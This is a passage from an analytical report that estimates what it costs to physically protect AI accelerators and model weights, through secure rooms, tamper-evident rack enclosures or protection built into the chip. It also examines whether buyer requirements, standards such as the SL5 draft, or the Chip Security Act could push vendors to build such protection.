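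The price also determines what an hour of lost computing costs. Spread over five years, the $8 million price comes to $183 an hour. Data Gravity uses a rate of $196 per kilowatt per month for data-centre space, which adds $61 an hour for a rack that draws 227 kilowatts. An idle Rubin rack therefore costs its owner roughly $240 an hour, and more if a customer would have paid for the time.

### Who pays for what

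| Cost | Chip package | Tray | Rack | Room | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Part of each new chip | Once per tray model | Once per rack standard | Once per building | Chip designer, enclosure maker or building owner |
| Parts | In every accelerator | 27 enclosures per rack | One enclosure per rack | Doors, locks and sensors | Hardware buyer; building owner for rooms |
| Certification | Once per chip design | Once per tray model | Once per rack model | Every room | Vendor; building owner for rooms |
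| Construction | None | None | Little | Walls, entrance and shielding | Building owner |
| Guards | Few, if the chip erases its own secrets | Few, if the tray does | Few, if the rack does | Most, day and night | Site operator |
| Cooling | A thin layer that conducts heat | Openings in every tray | One heat exchanger | Barriers in the pipes | Hardware buyer or building owner |
| Slower repairs | Little change | One tray at a time | The whole rack stops | An escort for every visit | Site operator |
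| Computing time lost per false alarm | 1 accelerator | 4 accelerators | 72 accelerators | 576 accelerators | Site operator or its customers |
| Accelerators destroyed if a false alarm disables them | $55,000 | $220,000 | $4 million | $32 million | Hardware owner, unless a warranty covers it |

Whoever pays first will usually try to pass the cost on, through chip prices, rent or the price of computing time. In a shared building, whether they can do so depends on the lease. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) warn in *Leasing SCIF Space* that the 2025 revision of ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where intelligence is handled, will substantially affect landlords, developers and contractors. The revision is the largest in 15 years and significantly changes the rules on radio and electromagnetic threats. A tenant who needs such a room should settle in advance who pays for upgrades when the rules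 change again.

### Prices for protection

Secure rooms have the best-documented prices, though most of these are for offices. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts large rooms at around $500 per square foot and small or complex ones often above $1,000. A room of 40 square metres (430 square feet), enough for eight racks, would cost $430,000 at $1,000 per square foot.

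That may be far too low for a complete project. FEMA, the US emergency agency, estimated $6 million to $8 million for a single facility, including a cooler, with two years to finish the work (*Buildout of SCIF*, 2025). Some standard prices also leave out the alarms. The unit costs in DoD (2026), the US Department of Defense's price guide for military buildings, exclude intrusion detection equipment and its installation.

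The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), which expired in 2014, estimates the cost of a SCIF by adding a surcharge to the price of an ordinary office building. The part of the surcharge that depends on size falls from 60% of the base price for the smallest rooms to 30% for the largest. Electromagnetic shielding adds 100%, compared with 30% for a room that needs only soundproofing, so shielding affects the price more than size does. In the guidance's example of a 7,500-square-foot room in the United States, security staff to oversee construction cost $1.7 million, more than the $1.5 million for the extra building work.

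FIPS 140-3 validation is cheap by comparison. NIST charges $16,000 to review a new Level 1 device and $19,000 for Level 4, plus $4,000 if a Level 4 review takes extra time. The small difference reflects NIST's paperwork more than the added difficulty of designing a Level 4 device. Testing laboratories charge separately, as NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) explains. Assuming a laboratory charges $200,000, certifying one enclosure design would cost up to $223,000. That is about $110 per rack for a company with 2,000 racks, but nearly 3% of the rack's price for a buyer who orders a custom enclosure for one rack.

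In Data Gravity's purchase orders, a 250-kilowatt coolant distribution unit, which contains a heat exchanger and pumps, adds about $32,000 to the cost of a rack. Its capacity would be enough for a Rubin rack, so this is a reasonable estimate for the heat exchanger that Petrie and Aarne suggest putting at the enclosure wall.

| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat exchanger for one rack | $32,000 | Data Gravity |
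| Alarmed rack enclosure | $40,000 | Assumed |
| Shielded rack enclosure | $100,000 | Assumed |
| HSM | $30,000 | Assumed |
| Level 4 validation fee | $19,000 to $23,000 | NIST |
| Laboratory testing | $200,000 | Assumed |
| Secure room, per square foot | $350 to over $1,000 | Area Development; Plante Moran |
| One guard | $50 an hour | Assumed |

The enclosure and heat exchanger together cost $72,000 per rack, or $1,000 per accelerator. The enclosure price is the least reliable figure, because nobody seems to have built one for a liquid-cooled AI rack. For comparison, Data Gravity finds that everything besides NVIDIA's own parts in a Blackwell Ultra rack, including steel, power equipment, cooling and assembly, costs less than 8% of the total, or under $400,000.

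### How much extra cost would buyers accept?

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, 5% if regulations required the protection, and 20% if it had high-level support. These figures do not measure what buyers have paid or said they would pay.

On an $8 million rack, these shares are $80,000 to $160,000, $400,000 and $1.6 million. The assumed $72,000 for an enclosure and heat exchanger is 0.9% of the rack's cost, below even the lowest limit of 1%. Measuring against the rack alone is stricter than Petrie and Aarne's design goal, which refers to the cost of the whole data centre. Bernstein's estimate of $47.3 billion for a one-gigawatt site with 3,557 racks works out at $13.3 million per rack, which would make each allowance about two-thirds larger.

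### When protection inside the chip becomes cheaper

Building protection into the accelerator has a large one-off design cost, *D*, and then a small cost per accelerator, *u*. Protection outside the accelerator needs much less design work but costs more for each accelerator, *r*. For *N* accelerators, the two cost the same when:

*D* + *uN* = *rN*, so *N* = *D* / (*r* − *u*)

Suppose *D* is $200 million, *u* is $200 and *r* is $1,000. The break-even point is then $200 million divided by $800, or 250,000 accelerators. Above that number, protection inside the chip is cheaper. Bernstein's one-gigawatt site would hold about 256,000 accelerators, slightly more than the break-even point. At NVIDIA's denser planning figure of 40,000 accelerators per 100 megawatts, a 625-megawatt site would reach the break-even point.

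All three values are assumptions, and the design cost is especially uncertain. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside research effort to develop an enclosure, a monitoring processor and their software would cost $10 million to $100 million. That effort would modify existing equipment rather than redesign a leading accelerator, so the estimate is only a loose guide. Halving *D* to $100 million would halve the break-even point to 125,000.

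The cost of designing an outside enclosure is small enough to ignore. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that is at most $3 million.

#### How repairs and false alarms change the answer

Repairs make outside protection more expensive. At the 3.6 accelerator repairs per rack per year used earlier, technicians would open a sealed rack 18 times in five years. If each visit stops the whole rack for four hours, the lost time costs $960. A second person, an inspection and new seals add an assumed $1,040, bringing the cost of each visit to $2,000. Over five years that is $36,000 per rack, or $500 per accelerator, and the break-even point falls to 154,000. This assumes that accelerators with built-in protection need no extra precautions during repairs.

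False alarms could cancel this advantage if the chip responds by permanently disabling itself. If they destroyed an assumed 0.1% of accelerators a year, the expected loss over five years would be $275 per accelerator. At 0.3% a year, it would be $825. Adding the $200 for parts, built-in protection would then cost more than the $1,000 outside enclosure, however many accelerators the vendor sold. A chip that only erases its keys avoids this loss.

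| Case | Outside protection, per accelerator | Inside the chip, per accelerator | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $1,000 | $200 | 250,000 |
| Sealed racks are slower to repair | $1,500 | $200 | 154,000 |
| False alarms destroy 0.1% of chips a year | $1,000 | $475 | 381,000 |
| Both | $1,500 | $475 | 195,000 |
| Each rack enclosure serves two generations of racks | $500 | $200 | 667,000 |
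| Secure rooms replace the rack enclosures | $375 | $200 | 1.14 million |

In the last case, eight racks share one perimeter, which lowers the cost per rack. At $500 per square foot, the room costs about $27,000 per rack, or $375 per accelerator, excluding guards. The operator of a large site that can rely on rooms alone therefore has little financial reason to want protection in the chip.

#### Whose accelerators count?

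*N* is the number of accelerators the designer sells across all buyers. An owner with 576 accelerators in eight racks could not justify paying for a $200 million design alone. But if the designer sold a million protected accelerators, the protection would cost $200 per accelerator for design and $200 for parts, or about $230,000 for this owner. Enclosures and heat exchangers for the eight racks would cost $576,000.

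Building the protection into every accelerator works less well if many buyers don't want it. If only half the buyers would otherwise have paid for an enclosure, the average saving is $500 per accelerator instead of $1,000, and the break-even point rises to 667,000 accelerators. If only one in five would have, the average saving is $200, which just covers the parts, and the designer never recovers its $200 million.

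### Three sites compared

The table compares five-year costs for an enclave of eight racks, a training site with 2,000 racks, and the company that rents space in a shared hall for the one rack it owns. All three use sealed, alarmed racks that erase their secrets after an alarm. Several figures depend on the assumptions above. The table also assumes that two guards are always on duty in the enclave and ten at the training site, and that the enclave and the company have two HSMs each and the training site has 20.

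| Five-year cost | Enclave, 8 racks | Training site, 2,000 racks | Shared hall, 1 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosures and heat exchangers | $580,000 | $144 million | $72,000 |
| Secure rooms | $7 million | $54 million | None |
| Guards | $4.4 million | $22 million | Included in the rent |
| HSMs | $60,000 | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| Slower repairs | $290,000 | $72 million | $36,000 |
| False alarms | $14,000 | $33 million | $2,000 |
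| Total | $12.3 million | $325 million | $170,000 |
| Share of the racks' price | 19% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

#### The enclave

The room and guards make up more than 90% of the enclave's costs. The table uses the middle of FEMA's estimate for the room, but at $1,000 per square foot the room would cost $430,000, and the enclave's total cost would fall to about 9% of the racks' price. That still exceeds the 5% that Petrie and Aarne consider tolerable under regulation, so the enclave needs an owner who cares much more about security than price. Adding racks is the easiest way to reduce this percentage. The same $7 million room adds 11% to the cost of eight racks, but would add less than 1% to the cost of 100, if it could hold them.

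Delay can cost as much as construction. Plante Moran reports that government accreditation takes six to 18 months, on top of planning and building. Assuming a five-year life, the eight racks would lose $6.4 million of their value if they stood idle for six months. The SL5 draft would let a company accredit its own room, which might avoid the wait. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. FEMA's project allows two years, so a company that wants to be able to move that quickly has to pay for the room before it knows whether it will need it.

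#### The training site

The training site spends most on enclosures and repairs, because the cost of its rooms and guards is spread over 2,000 racks. 卜 reports that Bernstein puts the staff of even the largest data centres at eight to ten people, which looks low for a site with 20 accelerator repairs a day. Keeping ten guards on duty around the clock would take about 50 people, but their pay over five years would be only 0.14% of the racks' price.

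Lost computing time is less predictable. Each of the two false alarms a day assumed earlier can interrupt a training job that uses every rack. The table assumes that the job resumes after one minute, which costs $8,000. Jobs of this size already stop so often for other reasons that they have to recover quickly. If each false alarm stopped the job for ten minutes, the cost of false alarms would rise from $33 million to $296 million, and protection would cost 3.7% of the racks' price. A site with interruptions that long may save more by improving its sensors or its recovery software than by finding cheaper enclosures.

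Protecting a large site against the most capable states would cost more than this table suggests. Shielded racks at the assumed price would add another 1.25%, and the SL5 draft also requires staff vetting, protected cable routes and two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between facilities. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars and proposes that the US government own them, after small pilot projects that run finished models. That figure includes the data centre itself, and Bernstein estimates that an ordinary one-gigawatt site costs $47 billion.

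#### The rack in a shared hall

The company in the shared hall pays little because it has no room or guards of its own. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock would cost $4.4 million over five years, more than half the price of its rack. Plante Moran describes secure rooms that government contractors can rent or share, but these are mainly office space, and few are likely to have the power and cooling for a Rubin rack. For a single rack, a sealed enclosure with automatic erasure is the cheapest serious protection.

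#### Where the cheapest option changes

The two guards for a guarded room cost $4.4 million regardless of the number of racks. If the room costs $500 per square foot, using it instead of rack enclosures saves $45,000 per rack, so the room is cheaper above about 97 racks. At $1,000 per square foot, it saves only $18,000 per rack and is cheaper above about 240 racks. Protection inside the chip becomes cheaper than rack enclosures only at around 250,000 accelerators, or about 3,500 racks, and cheaper than rooms only at more than a million accelerators.

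### Equal spending, unequal security

These thresholds don't account for differences in protection. A guarded hall of 100 racks may cost the same as 100 sealed racks, but technicians work in the hall about once a day, and its walls don't stop one of them from opening the wrong tray. Sealed racks would detect this, so they are better value for an owner worried about insiders, even where the guarded hall is cheaper.

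The training site and the company in the shared hall both spend about 2% of the price of their racks on protection, but only the training site gets its own walls and guards. A thief who wants a particular model will choose the easiest place to steal it. If a company spends $12.3 million on an enclave and then runs the same model on a rented rack with $170,000 of protection, much of the larger sum is wasted. Security budgets should therefore depend on the value of the weights, which is the same at every site that holds a full copy, rather than on the price of the racks.

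What is worth buying also depends on who the attacker is. The operator's guards may stop thieves, but they do not protect a customer from the operator. For the $4.4 million that two guards cost over five years, the operator could buy enclosures and heat exchangers for about 60 racks. The enclosures would help the customer only if the operator could not switch off their alarms.

Even expensive protection inside the chip would not stop an interposer on the server's ordinary memory, so a buyer of protected chips would still need at least a tamper switch on every tray lid.

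## Whether requirements lead vendors to build protection into hardware

An owner can add tamper switches, enclosures and guards, but only a chip designer can put protection inside the accelerator's package. No designer seems to have announced an AI accelerator that detects physical intrusion and erases its secrets. Customers with strict security requirements might create the demand for one. The argument that they will has five premises:

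1. Buyers have to protect every place where confidential data is unencrypted.
2. Protecting those places from outside the chip costs buyers more.
3. Buyers have enough leverage to make vendors do it for them.
4. Vendors can deliver the protection before buyers need it.
5. Nobody accepts a guarded building as a substitute.

As of December 2026, the premises about leverage and buildings look weakest.

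Even if all five were true, the argument would cover only the protection of secrets. Buyers have little reason to pay for hardware that enforces limits on their own use, so a government would have to require it. The US government tried something similar in 1993, when it announced the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with a built-in back door for officials, but it had given up by 1996. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a think-tank paper that favours security mechanisms in AI chips, uses Clipper as its example of a bad mechanism.

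### What the SL5 draft tells buyers to demand

The SL5 draft has the most demanding purchasing rules for AI accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues apply them to those in Weight Enclaves, the isolated groups of machines that work directly with model weights. Tamper protection has to cover every place where confidential data is in plaintext, including the arithmetic circuits and the HBM, not just the root of trust. Chip makers also have to guard against tampering during design, manufacture and assembly, because a backdoor added in the factory could bypass every other protection.

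Contracts have to list tamper protection as a functional requirement, alongside a root of trust, encrypted links, attestation, checks on the code that runs, and memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls. They also have to let the buyer assess a sample before accepting delivery. The draft's example checks are whether the server's own software can read protected memory, whether attestations are valid, and whether the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware. An accelerator with no tamper sensors could pass all three. A careful buyer would also have specialists try to open several accelerators, after agreeing with the vendor on what counts as failure.

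The draft lets each organisation choose tamper sensors and responses based on its own risk assessment. This is sensible while nobody has built a suitable enclosure, but a company that wants to spend little can decide that very little protection is enough.

#### Why buyers have to ask early

Thiergart and colleagues write that influence over vendors' plans "cannot be gained retroactively". A designer first chooses the chip's architecture, including where keys are stored and which circuits can read the memory. Engineers then work out the detailed layout and, at tapeout, send it to the factory. Changing the circuits after that means revising the layout and manufacturing the chip again. A tamper sensor inside the package also needs space, wiring and a connection to the circuit that erases the keys, all of which compete with features that make the chip faster.

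A buyer who first asks for tamper protection when a chip goes on sale is too late for that chip, and probably for its successor. If a new generation appears every year and each takes three years to develop, the next two are already under way.

#### Encryption as the easier answer

Vendors can also respond by keeping data in plaintext in fewer places. The SL5 draft calls for data to be encrypted when it enters and leaves the accelerator, so that the server's CPU never handles plaintext. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell falls short of this because its memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's trusted execution environment. They consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, promising because it does not depend on that environment.

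Such a design would make the 2025 attacks on server memory much less useful for stealing weights. Vendors will probably prefer it to tamper sensors, since it also protects against remote attackers and causes no false alarms. NVIDIA's rack-wide encryption is a step in this direction. However, the package would still contain plaintext, and the draft's tamper rule would still apply to that plaintext.

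### Who has to follow these rules?

Nobody currently requires vendors to build tamper protection into hardware. The SL5 draft is version 0.1 of a voluntary standard. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as a supplement to NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls. US agencies already use that catalogue, so the supplement would be easier to adopt. The catalogue's own control on tampering requires only "a tamper protection program".

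Other recent guidance is less demanding. NIST's draft on AI data centres does not call for seals, sensors or enclosures. The European standards body ETSI has published requirements for AI computing platforms. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, they include secure start-up, isolation between users of an accelerator, and decryption tied to particular hardware. The article does not mention protection against someone opening a server.

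A voluntary standard may not be enough. IAPS argues that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because some of the harm from losing their model weights can fall on competitors and national security. It recommends an official standard for AI data centres, which governments could use in purchasing and export rules and companies could use to prove their security to insurers and investors.

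Under the assumptions used earlier, rack enclosures for fewer than about 250,000 accelerators are cheaper than protection built into the hardware, so the claim that outside protection costs more is true only above that number.

### What happened when buyers demanded security before

#### Federal purchasing under FIPS 140

NIST published the first version of FIPS 140 in January 1994. US agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified data must use products validated against the standard, and a 2002 law removed their power to waive it. In response, many vendors had products validated, and by 2023 NIST's certificate numbers had passed 4,500.

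But agencies can usually choose a low level, and most certificates are for Level 1 or 2, which don't require a device to detect tampering. Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 devices in 2025. The rule made validation routine but didn't create a mass market for strong physical protection.

#### Payment terminals

Rules for card terminals worked better. In the mid-2000s, the major card networks agreed on common security requirements for devices where customers enter their PINs. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the networks founded in 2006, later took over these requirements. Approved terminals must detect when somebody opens them and erase their cryptographic keys. Ordinary shops now use terminals that have tamper switches and meshes and cost a few hundred dollars.

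The protection is real but imperfect. In 2008, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson used needles to defeat two terminals that had passed the industry's security evaluations.

Most of the premises were true for payment terminals. Card networks could refuse to approve a terminal, and a maker without approval had few customers. Shops couldn't put a guard beside every till. Terminals are also small and cool, so a mesh is much easier to fit around them than around an accelerator.

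#### Trusted platform modules

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small chip that stores keys and records which software a computer started. The US Department of Defense began requiring TPMs, where available, in its new computers in 2007. Microsoft required them in most new Windows 10 computers from 2016 and made them a condition for running Windows 11 in 2021. They are now in nearly all new PCs, and CNAS notes that video games use them to prevent cheating.

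TPMs protect against altered start-up software, but less well against someone with physical possession of the computer. On some laptops that unlock their drives without a PIN, researchers have used cheap equipment to read the drive's encryption key from the wires between the TPM and the processor. The TPM requirement did not cover those wires, just as Intel's and AMD's promises do not cover a device on the memory bus.

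#### Shared designs from cloud companies

Cloud companies have had some success by writing specifications themselves. In 2017, Microsoft contributed Cerberus, a design for checking server firmware, to the Open Compute Project, through which large data-centre operators share hardware designs. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open root of trust that designers can build into their chips. So large customers can persuade competing vendors to work on one security component. Caliptra protects the accelerator's identity and start-up code, but it does not put a tamper-detecting barrier around the memory that holds the weights.

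### How much leverage do AI companies have?

The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the small number of AI hardware vendors reduces buyers' leverage. A buyer who wants tamper protection can't get it by switching from NVIDIA to AMD, since neither offers it on accelerators. A vendor that can sell every accelerator it makes also loses little by turning down a difficult customer.

Large buyers get changes to the equipment around the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne report that Amazon uses its own network cards in its 72-accelerator NVIDIA racks. They also describe the Datacenter Secure Control Module, a standard for a plug-in board that holds the management controller. NVIDIA's rack mostly follows this standard, but its board is 10% smaller. Buyers have more choice over network cards and management boards because several companies make them, whereas only NVIDIA can change the inside of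 an NVIDIA package.

Apple put tamper switches on its own Private Cloud Compute servers but announced no equivalent for the NVIDIA-based ones in Google's data centres. It may have asked for one privately. But if a company as large as Apple could not get one, or did not think it worth the trouble, smaller buyers are unlikely to do better.

Companies that design their own accelerators can add protection without having to persuade a vendor. Google, for example, could build it into its TPUs and rent them to AI companies that want it. That may be the most likely way for the first protected accelerator to reach the market, though Google has announced no such plan.

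Cloud providers often buy the accelerators, but their customers have more need of the protection because they worry about what the provider's staff might do to the hardware. Those customers can influence NVIDIA only indirectly, by preferring providers with better-protected machines.

### How long would protection inside the chip take?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in the development of the most advanced models. This is the sum of 1 to 4 years to change all the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years until the older accelerators are no longer useful. The time until the older accelerators are no longer useful is based on an investigation by the research institute Epoch AI, while Petrie and Aarne call the design time a rough estimate. NVIDIA doesn't publish its schedules, but according to some of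 Petrie and Aarne's sources, a major change of architecture takes three years from design to release. The 3.7 to 7.9 years start only when the manufacturer begins active work, assumed in the table to be in December 2026.

| Design time | First protected accelerators | Older accelerators no longer useful for the most advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | December 2027 | August 2030 to November 2031 |
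| 3 years | December 2029 | August 2032 to November 2033 |
| 4 years | December 2030 | August 2033 to November 2034 |

The relevant column depends on the goal. A company that wants to protect its own weights needs only enough protected accelerators for its enclaves, even if others still use old ones. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which would be possible only if the design took three years or less. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. An agreement that limits everyone's training runs has to wait much longer, because developers could use unprotected accelerators to get around it.

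The second period also depends on how fast the world adds computing power. Suppose vendors stop selling unprotected accelerators, and total computing power then grows by a factor *g* each year. If nobody retires old accelerators, their share of the total falls to *s* after

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*)

years. If old accelerators stop mattering at 5% of the total, this takes 3.3 years when computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, but 7.4 years when it grows 1.5-fold. Petrie and Aarne likewise expect displacement to take longer if growth slows.

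### What retrofits can do meanwhile

Petrie and Aarne aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, so that the protection could go into the data centres planned for 2025 to 2030. New chips can no longer meet that date, but changes to the equipment around existing chips might.

The plug-in management board is a promising place to start because an owner can replace it without replacing the main circuit board, and it already receives information such as the server's power use. A new version could also read the tray's lid switches and sign the readings for a remote customer. One disadvantage, according to Petrie and Aarne, is that the board is not on the main data path, so an attacker may be able to feed it false readings.

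A replacement network card can encrypt everything that leaves the server and observe how the accelerators communicate. It can also read their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) directly, which would help an inspector check what the accelerators are doing. But NVIDIA's confidential computing currently blocks other companies' devices from reading this memory, so an owner has to choose between letting the card monitor it and using confidential computing to protect the data.

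New firmware could make the accelerator respond to an alarm. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each accelerator, and one of them can reach the memory controllers. NVIDIA might therefore be able to add a command that overwrites the HBM when a lid switch trips, without changing the chip. Buyers would still need NVIDIA's cooperation because only NVIDIA can sign such firmware, but new firmware is a much smaller request than a new package. The firmware should also treat a lost signal from the switch as an alarm.

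Good retrofits could also reduce buyers' demand for integrated protection. If a $72,000 enclosure and heat exchanger satisfy a buyer's security team, the buyer has less reason to press NVIDIA for something better.

### Do strong buildings reduce demand for strong chips?

Physical security requirements probably won't lead vendors to build protection into hardware, at least where companies protect their own weights in their own data centres. Intel and AMD already treat physical security as the operator's job, and a company that has paid for guards and thick walls will find it hard to argue that the chip should provide the same protection.

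The SL5 draft requires both secure rooms and tamper-protected accelerators. But a company's own security officer can approve the room, and its own risk assessment determines the tamper protection, so the company could conclude that lid switches are enough inside a guarded room. That would be reasonable for many threats, but it would give a chip designer little reason to change the chip's package.

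US intelligence agencies let staff leave secret material outside safes in a well-guarded room, and they use computers there without putting each processor in a tamper-detecting enclosure. Vendors can ask why model weights need more protection than some of the government's most sensitive information. One answer is that technicians open AI racks several times a year and could leave with a whole model on a few drives.

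A secure building is a poor substitute for protected hardware when the customer doesn't trust whoever runs the building. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permits to push many data centres outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. Demand for protected chips is therefore more likely to come from companies that rent accelerators or place them abroad than from those with the most secure buildings.

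### The Chip Security Act

The closest thing to a legal requirement is a US bill, the Chip Security Act, which mainly concerns where exported accelerators are, not whether anyone has opened them. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) reports a 42–0 committee vote for the bill. In December 2026, the House included it in its final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Congress had not passed the defence bill by 9 December.

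*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga (2026) proposed for the defence bill in June, would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require that exported AI accelerators have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether somebody has diverted them to a forbidden country. An accelerator could comply without tamper sensors, because the mechanism could be an on-site audit, a statement from a trusted company that it still controls the accelerators, or a location check, in which a server measures how quickly the accelerator answers a signal.

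Under Huizenga's text, the Commerce Department's rule "may include" a duty to report evidence of tampering. Earlier versions were stricter. The original Senate bill required exporters to report credible information about tampering, and under the March 2026 committee version the rule still "includes" such a duty, according to a passage quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

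The Secretary would also have two years to study ways to prevent tampering, including how much they cost and how much it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. After that, the Secretary "may" require better mechanisms within another two years. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, points out that the process could take four years, and that the 2025 version allowed one year for the study and made the requirement mandatory. If the act became law in December 2026 and vendors waited for the final rule before starting design work, the first accelerators built to comply might not appear until sometime between late 2031 and late 2034.

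Several limits make the act less useful for tamper protection. It would not apply to accelerators inside the United States, where many of the most valuable models run. Its definition of covered chips leaves out CPUs but includes some complete computers. It does not direct the Secretary to require anything that hinders an accelerator's function, "such as a kill switch", and a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator might count as one. It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The final law could differ from Huizenga's text.

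The debate over the act shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge what vendors can do. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could implement the requirements. NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster's account is a reason to have independent engineers assess any claim that a tamper-detecting package is impossible. It doesn't mean that NVIDIA could easily build one, because a location check can run in firmware.

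### Four ways to put pressure on vendors

| Approach | What would have to change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules | Governments and AI companies write physical tests into contracts and reject accelerators that fail | A vendor with enough other customers can refuse |
| Regulation | Congress requires tamper protection instead of a study, and includes accelerators inside the United States | Slow, and open to lobbying |
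| Subsidies | A government pays for a working prototype and for outsiders to attack it | Nobody has to buy the result |
| Joint buying | Competing AI companies agree on one specification and commit to orders years ahead | Members may drop out when they need accelerators quickly |

Purchasing rules are the easiest requirements to introduce because a single agency or company can adopt them on its own. Experience with FIPS 140 suggests that the rules should specify the protection itself, because if any certificate is enough, vendors will mostly get the cheapest one.

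Regulation can bring protection to buyers who would not otherwise pay for it, but vendors can resist regulation. The Business Times reports that NVIDIA led a lobbying effort in 2025 that removed another export measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. CNAS proposes exempting accelerators with approved security features from new export restrictions, which vendors might welcome because those that invested in protection could keep selling abroad. This would help against tampering only if the approved features included tamper protection, and CNAS warns that commercial mechanisms are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

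Subsidies would help produce a working example, which is currently lacking. IAPS suggests two new programme managers for hardware and supply-chain security at DARPA, the US military's research agency, along with grants and prizes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the price of a large data centre. A prototype that survived independent attacks would make it harder for vendors to dismiss built-in protection.

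Joint purchasing would most directly address buyers' lack of leverage. At $55,000 each, an order of 250,000 accelerators is worth about $14 billion. At that volume, the design cost and parts assumed earlier would add $1,000 per accelerator, or 1.8%, within the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne guess buyers would tolerate in typical cases. The group behind the SL5 draft already includes security engineers from leading AI companies, data-centre providers and representatives of chip makers. It could turn the draft into a shared specification, but its members have not committed to buying anything, and companies racing to release models may be unwilling to wait three years for a safer chip.

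The most promising approach is probably to fund a prototype first and then use a joint purchase order to get it into production, while retrofits protect the accelerators already in use. Regulation would still be necessary for hardware that limits what its owners can do, because few buyers would choose to pay for it.
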